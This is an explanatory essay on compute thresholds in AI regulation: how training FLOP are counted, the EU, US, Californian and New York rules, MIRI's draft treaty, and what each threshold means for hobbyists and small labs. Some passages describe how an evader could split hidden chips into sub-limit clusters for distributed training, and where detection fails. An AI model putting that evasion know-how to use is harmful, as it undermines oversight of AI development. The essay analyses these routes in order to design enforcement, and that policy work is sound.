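# Setting compute thresholds so that ordinary computing and hobbyist work are not caught by mistake

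## What a compute threshold measures and whom it can catch by mistake

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation above which a legal duty or ban applies to an AI model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted an international agreement under which monitoring would begin at 10^22. The highest of these thresholds is ten thousand times the lowest, so they could affect very different groups of people.

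### Counting operations

Compute in these rules is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into producing a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the speed of a chip or a group of chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which executes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week. At that pace it would reach 10^22 FLOP in just over a year. Because a limit on total compute has no time limit, even a slow machine will cross it if it runs for long enough.

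A small difference in the exponent is a large difference in compute, because each step up multiplies the amount by ten. For example, 10^24 operations is a hundred times 10^22. The cost of renting chips grows at the same rate. Heim and Koessler estimate it at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, which implies about $7,000 for 10^22.

Nobody counts the operations one at a time. Developers estimate the total by one of two routes, and the simpler starts from the design of the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer runs the model forwards to make a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter, and then backwards to work out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. That gives:

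training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The shortcut leaves out some of the work, mainly a part that grows with the length of the passages in the training text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the shortcut with a fuller calculation for Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B. The shortcut gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the fuller calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the shortcut should count only those parameters.

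Training compute depends as much on the number of training tokens as on the number of parameters, so a model's size is a poor guide to it. In one example from the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, a model with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, a model with only 600 million parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

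The other route starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models.

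Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a hobby-scale project, is a free set of programs for training a small chatbot from scratch. Training one of its models, which has 1.9 billion parameters, on 38 billion tokens took about 33 hours on eight H100s, the successor to the A100, and cost about $800.

- From the design: 6 × 1.9 billion × 38 billion ≈ 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP.
- From the hardware: 8 chips × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 50% × 118,800 seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

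The 50% is a guess, though the Commission also uses 50% in its own examples. The hardware route would give 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP with 20% and 5.6 × 10^20 with 60%. The design route doesn't require such a guess in this case. For a smaller model from the same programs, the log in *NanoChat Speedrun Model* (2025) records a software count of 3.92 × 10^19 FLOP, close to the formula's 3.78 × 10^19.

Erben and colleagues report that the two routes generally agree to within a factor of two, and the Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. Errors of that size matter for a run that will finish close to a threshold, but not for Karpathy's model, which used less than a twentieth of 10^22.

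Precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, complicates the hardware route further. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so two people who run the same chips for the same week can end up with totals that differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues note that a model trained with 32-bit numbers does only marginally better than a 16-bit one with the same FLOP total, which is a reason to count this way. But any estimate of how long a set of chips needs to reach a threshold then depends on the precision and utilisation assumed. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That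 is right for 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers and the same utilisation, it would take four years.

Researchers and regulators also disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on bulk data. Fine-tuning, the further training that follows, typically added about 1% in the cases they knew of, and developers repeat it so often that measuring compute again each time would be a burden. When the Commission assesses systemic risk, it generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including generating private synthetic training data, but excludes safety tests and failed experiments. The narrow count has become less useful over time. In 2025 Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened as developers found other ways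 to use computation to improve a model.

### Why regulators count computation at all

MIRI says it would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody knows that until the model exists. A developer can calculate training compute from the plan, before training starts. Compute also roughly tracks capability. With methods and data held fixed, models trained with more compute make better predictions, and better predictions tend to go with greater abilities. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a suitably high threshold should not catch students and small firms, even without a list of exemptions, at least until computing gets cheaper. Outsiders can also check compute, in principle, from the hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips and a great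 deal of electricity, both hard to hide, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. How well checking works in practice is less certain, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) faults existing policies for assuming that their hardware controls are feasible without demonstrating it. Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of training compute, call it "a very crude proxy" for risk and want it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe thresholds in general as "often imperfect but necessary".

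### Three kinds of line

The figures so far all limit the total FLOP used in training. Governments can also set a threshold on the capacity of a cluster, meaning a group of chips that work together, or on the performance of a single chip. These three kinds of threshold go wrong in different ways.

A training compute threshold applies only to people who train AI models. Rendering films or running weather simulations doesn't count towards it, however long the work runs. The threshold can wrongly catch AI developers whose models take a lot of compute to train but are harmless, such as an academic group or a company with a model for one narrow job. A second condition, such as requiring that the model be general-purpose, can exempt some of them. The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 to help decide which models count as general-purpose, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines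 for GPAI Models* explains that a specialised model for weather forecasting or transcription stays outside the definition even above that figure.

A threshold on cluster capacity applies regardless of what the machines are doing. Executive Order 14110 had one alongside its training threshold, a reporting requirement for clusters above a certain speed. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.) A physics department with three eight-H100 servers in one room would exceed that limit whether the servers were simulating galaxies, running someone else's chatbot or switched off.

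A threshold on chip performance applies even earlier, when someone buys or ships the hardware. The United States uses such limits in its export controls on advanced chips. This kind of threshold can mistakenly catch someone who owns just one device and bought it for games, video editing or engineering work. It also misses anyone who gets the same capacity by linking many slower chips.

MIRI's draft needs the first two kinds of threshold. Its rule applies to training, but inspectors cannot see from outside how much compute a training run has used, so the draft has them monitor the places where a run could use a large amount.

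### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive when it catches people or activities it was not meant for, and under-inclusive when it misses those it was meant for. Most rules are a little of both. With a numerical threshold, the balance between the two depends on where the number sits, as a few real training runs show when they are placed on a scale:

```
Training compute in FLOP (each mark is ten times the one before)

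10^19     10^20     10^21     10^22     10^23     10^24     10^25     10^26
  |---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|
        1         2                      3        4       5         6

1  small nanochat model                        3.9 x 10^19
2  larger nanochat model                       4.3 x 10^20
3  language model, 3.8 billion parameters      7.5 x 10^22
4  language model, 1 billion parameters        6.5 x 10^23
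5  DeepSeek-R1                                 about 4 x 10^24
6  Llama 3.1 405B                              3.8 x 10^25
```

A threshold at 10^25 catches only Llama. If the rule was written for systems like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, that threshold is too high. A threshold at 10^24 catches DeepSeek-R1 too. At 10^22, the rule also catches two small language models of a kind that few people consider dangerous, along with anyone else whose training run falls in the same range. Lowering the threshold reduces the chance of missing a system that matters, but it also catches more people whose work does not.

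A single compute threshold cannot catch every dangerous model and spare every harmless one, because a model's danger depends on more than its training compute. Heim and Koessler observe that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. A worrying tool could therefore use far less compute than a harmless chatbot, and any threshold low enough to catch the tool would also catch the chatbot. Executive Order 14110 dealt with this by adding a separate threshold, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

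How much mistaken coverage is acceptable depends on what a rule requires of the people it catches. Filling in a form might take a student an afternoon, but needing prior approval may end the project. Heim and Koessler conclude that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. MIRI deliberately pairs strict requirements with a low threshold because it thinks missing a dangerous model could be catastrophic, and it accepts a good deal of inconvenience to avoid that.

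### Two separate worries

Even so, MIRI's post says the thresholds should not be so low "that they interfere with non-AI computing activities", nor so low that people violate them by mistake. Sastry and colleagues similarly recommend that governments exclude both non-AI computing and small-scale AI from any controls. The two concerns involve different people and call for different remedies.

A training threshold, however low, cannot apply directly to a physics department, film studio or gamer doing non-AI computing, because none of them is training a model. Its enforcement can still affect them. Anyone checking whether a cluster is training AI has to find the cluster and learn something about its work, and the more kinds of AI computation a rule covers, the more they have to learn. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes this point about proposals to count all the compute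 a model uses, in deployment as well as training. These would be more intrusive than a check for large training runs, because the regulator would need to know what the compute was for. A generous cluster limit would protect the physics department, as would a reliable way to tell a simulation from a training run without inspecting the contents of either.

Students, hobbyists and small laboratories that train models could break a compute limit by accident. Distinguishing AI from other computing does not protect them, because they are doing AI work. Their safety depends on how far their training compute falls below the threshold and whether they can calculate it beforehand. According to MIRI, one advantage of FLOP limits is that developers can estimate the figure before training, which makes accidental violations less likely than under a limit on capabilities. Raising the training threshold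 gives small developers more room, but it does not help a physics department if the cluster limit stays at 16 chips.

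## The case for a low line just above hobbyist scale

MIRI wants the compute threshold for AI training set just above hobbyist scale. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a full treaty text with commentary, written for a coalition of countries led by the United States and China. The aim is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the text soon and says the political will is missing.

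### What the draft would allow

The draft has one set of limits for training a new model and a tighter set for further training of an existing one.

| Compute used in the run | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
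| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

MIRI calls 10^22 FLOP the Monitored Threshold and 10^24 FLOP the Strict Threshold. Nobody needs permission or has to notify anyone to train a model below 10^22 FLOP. Karpathy's hobby model, which has 1.9 billion parameters, could have been trained on 23 times as much text without reaching 10^22 FLOP.

Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP starts, the agreement's technical body must receive all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and the code may use only methods on an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and can pause the run if it has concerns. All of these rules would apply even to a university group's run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

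The limits on further training affect anyone who adapts a released model. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models, since nobody could realistically stop them, but forbids large modifications. Only the new training counts towards the limit, so someone adapting Llama 3.1 405B doesn't have to count the compute Meta used to train it. By the usual formula, they could train it on about 4 billion more tokens before needing approval.

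The draft counts operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever count is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one. A 32-bit operation would presumably count as two, so someone training with 32-bit numbers on an old graphics card would use up the allowance twice as fast.

The technical body may also make exceptions. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the body's director-general considers safe. An exception could presume approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, or permit larger ones under supervision, but either the United States or China could veto it. A hospital group that wanted to train a scan-reading model with 3 × 10^22 FLOP would have to apply for approval until the technical body created an exception that covered it.

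A hobbyist who stays under 10^22 is still bound by the rest of the agreement. A separate article restricts research into better training methods at any scale, because better methods would let people build dangerous systems with less compute. The article's text covers methods that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed for general-purpose AI, but the commentary describes a ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train. On that broader reading, someone who found a faster way to train a small chatbot at home could breach the agreement however little compute they used.

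### Why MIRI wants the thresholds so low

In its explanation of the figures, MIRI accepts that a threshold set too low would deprive the world of a great deal of useful AI. It argues for a low threshold anyway because nobody knows how high is too high.

Formulas called scaling laws use a model's training compute to predict how well it will guess the next word of a text. MIRI sees two problems with using these predictions to set a safe limit. They don't show which practical abilities, such as doing AI research, will come with better word prediction. The formulas also assume fixed methods and data, and both were improving quickly when MIRI wrote in November 2025. By then AI companies were already saying they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance,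 where the right decision is to brake hard.

It also allowed for delay. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later, and it used an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. A 10^24 run at the start of the agreement would then be worth 3 to 9 × 10^24 in 2025 terms, which is roughly where DeepSeek-R1 stood. (In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the fall might be closer to 60-fold a year.)

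This reasoning supports a low threshold better than any particular number. If nobody knows whether 10^25 is safe, the same is true of 10^24. MIRI accepts this and describes the Strict Threshold as a gamble that 10^24 is not enough for superintelligence with the methods and data available before the agreement. The Monitored Threshold is a further gamble that 10^22 will not be enough even with methods that someone develops illegally afterwards.

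The two thresholds are based on experience with existing models. The higher one is just below the compute of some near-frontier models from 2025, which MIRI did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. Models at the lower one, according to the draft's commentary, have "so far appeared to be innocuous". By supervising runs between the two thresholds, the technical body would also find out whether methods were still improving despite the research ban, and could lower the thresholds if they were.

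### A week on 16 H100s

MIRI lists ordinary users among its secondary considerations and gives them only two sentences. It writes that "hobbyists and ordinary users won't accidentally violate" the 10^22 threshold through normal computing. According to the commentary on the draft, a run of that size would take around a week on 16 H100s, so hobbyists would not reach it by accident while training small, permitted models. MIRI offers no figures on what hobbyists train. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement makes a slightly weaker claim, that the thresholds exclude "most household and personal use".

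The week is easy to check:

- 16 chips × 990 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

For 10^24 the same chips need a hundred times as long, which is two years. MIRI assumes 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which gives the same speed as 16-bit numbers at 100%. It calls these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, everything takes two and a half times as long:

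| Number of H100s | 10^22, MIRI's assumptions | 10^22, 16-bit at 40% | 10^24, MIRI's assumptions | 10^24, 16-bit at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 292 days | 32 years | 80 years |
| 8 | 15 days | 37 days | 4 years | 10 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 18 days | 2 years | 5 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 2.9 days | 117 days | 292 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 7 hours | 12 days | 29 days |

MIRI's optimistic estimate of speed is cautious from a safety point of view, because a capable evader could reach the threshold that quickly. It understates the margin for hobbyists, since someone with less efficient software would take longer.

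MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At the speeds MIRI assumes, one home PC would have to train continuously for one to three years to reach 10^22 FLOP.

Cost also supports a low line. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run would cost about a million dollars, based on October 2025 rental prices for Nvidia's newer B200 chips. At the same price per FLOP, a 10^22 run would cost about $10,000. Karpathy's run cost roughly $3 per chip per hour. At that rate, MIRI's week on 16 H100s would cost about $8,500, and the slower 18-day run about $21,000.

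The arithmetic supports MIRI's claim that hobbyists won't cross the threshold by accident, since few people would spend $10,000 on rented chips without noticing. But a keen amateur with savings, a start-up or a university group could choose to spend that much, and would then have to involve the inspectors.

### The limit on chips

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities mainly helps enforce the ban on training at 10^24. Someone who stays within the limit would need two to five years to reach that level, but could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 in a week or a few weeks. The draft's commentary acknowledges that, on undeclared chips, the lower threshold would be feasible and the banned level "somewhat impractical". Between the two thresholds, a person with unmonitored chips could train without asking for approval, and the agreement would depend on their honesty or on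 somebody reporting them.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over any network. MIRI chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so home computers don't become a cluster just by being online. MIRI adds that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and that nobody would cross that limit "by having a few old gaming consoles laying around".

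That is clearly true of a few consoles at home, but less clear for a building full of PCs. By MIRI's ratio, 16 H100-equivalents equal between 48 and 160 consumer PCs. A university computer room or a games studio might have that many in one building, and under the commentary they would be monitored if their owners could configure them to train or run AI. The draft also covers research computing, since its examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer".

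MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A laboratory just above the limit would still own its chips, but it would probably have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. MIRI does not consider this too burdensome, because many people already rent computing that way. Governments could make the change easier by subsidising electricity or buying the chips.

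Some provisions have no lower size limit. The draft requires 14 days' notice and official approval for "any planned transfer of AI chips", and its definition of AI chips includes graphics processors. Read literally, that covers the sale of a second-hand gaming card. The commentary suggests the intention is only to watch sales above one H100-equivalent, and MIRI says the definition still needs more precision. Its plan for finding existing chips would also require location tracking, from the first day, on any chip that receives a performance or security update, which could affect someone with a single chip.

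MIRI tightened the hardware limit in April 2026. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers an evader who hides thousands of chips in small groups, each below the limit, and trains one model across all of them over the internet. The limit therefore now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the total in 16 H100s. According to MIRI, the change forces the evader to use five times as many groups and nearly doubles the cost.

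The memory limit also catches more honest owners whose chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Sixteen chips as fast as an H100 but with twice the memory used to be within the limit, and now anyone could keep at most eight of them unmonitored. The post repeats MIRI's aim that ordinary individuals should never break the rules by accident, but it does not estimate how many more owners the memory limit would catch.

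The training thresholds have not moved. The conference version of the agreement, which came out in July 2026, has the same 10^22 and 10^24.

### Objections from both directions

Readers who discussed MIRI's figures online thought them either too low to be politically feasible or possibly too high to be safe. One noted that 10^24 is far below the European Union's threshold, and further still below the 10^26 in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Policymakers might dismiss a plan that bans models their own rules do not treat as advanced. The same reader suspected that the legal thresholds were based more on political feasibility than on safety analysis. One of MIRI's authors agreed that the post could help here, since it had concentrated on safety.

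That reply doesn't make the plan any easier to pass. The difference in exponents also understates the gap, because the European and Californian laws let developers train above their thresholds if they meet certain duties, while MIRI would forbid it.

Another reader asked what would happen if 10^20 FLOP were enough to build superintelligence, which the reader thought possible. One H100 could perform that much computation in a little over a day. The reader concluded that no government could enforce a limit that low, so a good plan should avoid needing one.

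The draft agreement addresses this problem by restricting research. It says that if methods keep improving, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. It also says it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those computers, and that trying to do so is "certainly not morally desirable." The research ban is meant to keep the threshold from falling to the level of home PCs, but it would work only if the dangerous methods do not exist yet. If someone could already build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP and published techniques, neither the ban nor the threshold would stop them.

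A model trained within the limit might also become more capable if it uses more computation to answer each question. In a MIRI fellowship project, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined test scores for signs that this defeats the thresholds. Models with more training compute scored higher at every level of computation per answer, and increasing that computation brought diminishing gains. A model with a tenth of another's training compute could match it only by using well over ten times as much computation to answer.

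Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain workable but governments should allow for these gains when setting them, which is an argument for a lower line. The project's findings on models that generate training data for their successors were less reassuring, because the cost of producing such data is falling fast.

MIRI admits that enforcement is a weakness. It says clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, and its plan allows two years to find them all. *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026) estimates that governments would struggle to detect capacity below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if nobody is actively concealing it. On MIRI's assumptions, a cluster of that size could reach 10^24 FLOP in just over a day.

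MIRI gives a similar figure for what intelligence services could find by themselves. For anything smaller, it relies on domestic authorities, who would search sales records, interview technicians and inspect buildings. The lower the limit, the more of this work involves universities and small firms, and those that register voluntarily are the easiest to supervise.

### Other low lines

An earlier draft treaty for a global cap on compute also bans models above 10^24 FLOP, but its lower threshold is 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's. Karpathy's $800 run used a little under half of that lower threshold. Anyone developing a model between the two thresholds would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as risk assessments and independent audits.

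The same duty applies to anyone who uses such a model. That would include people who run a small downloaded chatbot at home, because even a model with 3.8 billion parameters can take 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans possession and use as well as development, whereas MIRI would let people keep the models they already have. These differences matter more to hobbyists than the factor of ten does.

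Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest a limit on hardware alone, of about eight unmonitored H100s, which is exactly what Karpathy rented. MIRI's draft says its own limit might have to come down to eight. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that something would be lost, but they argue that if the limit is too low, a few people can't pursue interesting projects, and if it is too high, everyone dies. That argument is decisive for readers who share their view of the danger. Readers who think catastrophe is unlikely, or that eighty chips are no more dangerous than eight, have much less reason to accept such a low limit.

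Yudkowsky and Soares expect little effect on ordinary computers. Another page on the site, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, says that an H100 costs around $30,000, needs a data centre's power and cooling, and is typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than a standard computer. That last comparison is with consumer CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every PC. Hobbyists mostly train models on graphics cards, and the gap there is much narrower, since MIRI's ratio for consumer hardware is 3 to 10.

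Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, tries to leave consumer hardware alone by regulating chip factories, large buyers and data centres. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan against the charge that people would need a licence for a laptop. Training one frontier model on phones and home computers would take 5 to 10% of the world's total, by the plan's estimate, and nobody could assemble that many in secret. But the plan leaves open capping production of consumer devices if it were on course to double, or having manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI.

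## The case for a high line that only the largest developers reach

The European Union, California and New York have set their main compute thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, at least a thousand times higher than the level at which MIRI would start monitoring. With thresholds this high, a small developer never needs to calculate its compute. Karpathy's larger hobby model would need about 23,000 times as much compute to reach 10^25 FLOP and 230,000 times as much to reach 10^26. Sixteen H100s, using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, would take 50 years to reach the lower threshold and 500 years to reach the higher one. A hobbyist could miscount by a factor of a hundred and still be far below both.

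Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale AI and non-AI computing from compute controls because they worry that such controls could invade people's privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. They want governments to focus on "industrial-scale compute" and to use the controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm has happened.

Heim and Koessler see the threshold as a first filter, and also want it to make companies building large models spend enough on understanding the risks. They think tests of the model, not its FLOP total, should then determine which safety measures it needs. Regulators could require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided they can lift them if the tests show no need. Heim and Koessler also think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. If so, a high threshold is easier to defend, because every other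 law still applies to models below it.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Training compute | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 | None | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Above 10^25 | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
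| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |

President Biden's executive order required companies to tell the government about any current or planned training run above 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the finished model from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order set no minimum cost for a training run and hardly needed one, since a run of that size cost about $70 million. The threshold was also higher than the training compute of any model on the market. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations.

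Gemini Ultra would have crossed the European line. A developer above 10^25 must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But the figure only creates a presumption, so the developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if its abilities or number of users justify that. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but it has no exemption for small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 cost only about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

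SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have applied only to models that passed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs. Developers would have had to calculate the cost at market prices for rented computing, so a university couldn't have treated donated supercomputer time as free. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only after using 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spending $10 million, which no hobbyist does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, notes that SB 1047 also put obligations on auditors and companies that supply computing, while SB 53 and RAISE apply only to developers.

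SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, has two tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, must publish basic information about the model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. Only a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. A small group that crossed 10^26 would therefore face only the first set of duties.

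New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with a cost test like the one in SB 1047. That version also covered some cheaper models, if a developer had spent more than $5 million training them to imitate a frontier model, and it exempted academic research at accredited universities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in exchange for amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including its $500 million revenue test.

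### What a money test adds

A training-cost test in effect raises the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. At MIRI's October 2025 estimate of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^26 costs $100 million, so a developer would have met SB 1047's compute and cost conditions at about the same time. If the price then halved, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a developer could train up to that level without the bill applying. This keeps small developers clear of the rule, but it also exempts models at least as capable as those it used to cover.

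A revenue test applies to the company rather than the training run, so it would still protect a small group if computing became cheap enough for the group to afford 10^26 operations. But revenue is a rough guide to who is doing frontier AI. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates as well as its own, so a large private university with a hospital could count as a major developer if it trained a model that big. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had nothing yet to sell would not count as one.

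Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, has proposed a test for federal law that avoids both problems. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would exclude the university's hospital income and include the laboratory's spending.

The duties in this proposal are much stricter than California's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by outsiders and for government power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks. Heim and Koessler advise that stricter duties need a higher threshold, yet Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The proposal relies on the money test to protect small developers.

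David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked that figure in October 2026, when a bill that Sacks attributed to Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thinks 10^25 no longer marks the frontier and would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. Sacks is right about the frontier, because about 30 public models had passed 10^25 by April 2025. Whether the bill would cover such start-ups depends on whether it kept the money test from Anthropic's proposal. If it did, a start-up that spent $10 million on a 10^25 run would be exempt until it was earning or spending hundreds of millions more.

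Other federal proposals also single out large companies. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft, places its mandatory duties mainly on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The law firm McGuireWoods expects this to affect only a few leading companies but warns businesses that Congress could extend the duties to smaller ones (McGuireWoods, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). Under another bill, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), licensed outside bodies would assess the safety arrangements of any "very large frontier developer".

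### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further and argue that the law should single out the large companies at the frontier, for instance by their annual spending on AI research and development, and attach duties to the company as a whole. Much of the danger depends on how a company behaves, including how well it guards its models and what it does with them before release, and a rule about one finished model can easily fail to cover that. A company-wide test also remains more effective if developers find ways to improve a model without adding much training compute.

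A pure spending test is the simplest rule for hobbyists, who know they haven't spent a billion dollars on research even if they don't know what a FLOP is. But it catches a big company whose AI work is harmless, such as one that spends heavily on recommending films, and it misses a small company with a dangerous model. Also requiring a company to exceed a compute threshold, as Anthropic does, deals with the first mistake but makes the second slightly worse, because a company below either threshold is exempt.

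Amodei's latest proposal would cover companies based on their position in the field. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and limits on the pace of the frontier itself. A newsletter summary, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), describes the plan as applying only to companies at or near the frontier.

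A company covered by the proposal would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, without waiting for release. After building a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help develop the next. It could not proceed with models that passed certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

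A rule that covers only developers near the frontier is very unlikely to catch a student by accident. A medium-sized company would find it harder to tell whether the rule applied to it, because any definition of "near" relative to the leaders depends on what other companies have built, and they keep some of that secret.

### How many models a high line would catch

Even a line that is high today catches more models each year. Kumar and Manning estimated in April 2025 how many models would have passed the European and American figures by the end of 2028:

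| Threshold | Public models, April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They began with the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023. They estimated that in 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of the training compute in their data. This supports the case for a high line, since a regulator could cover most of the compute by watching only the few biggest models.

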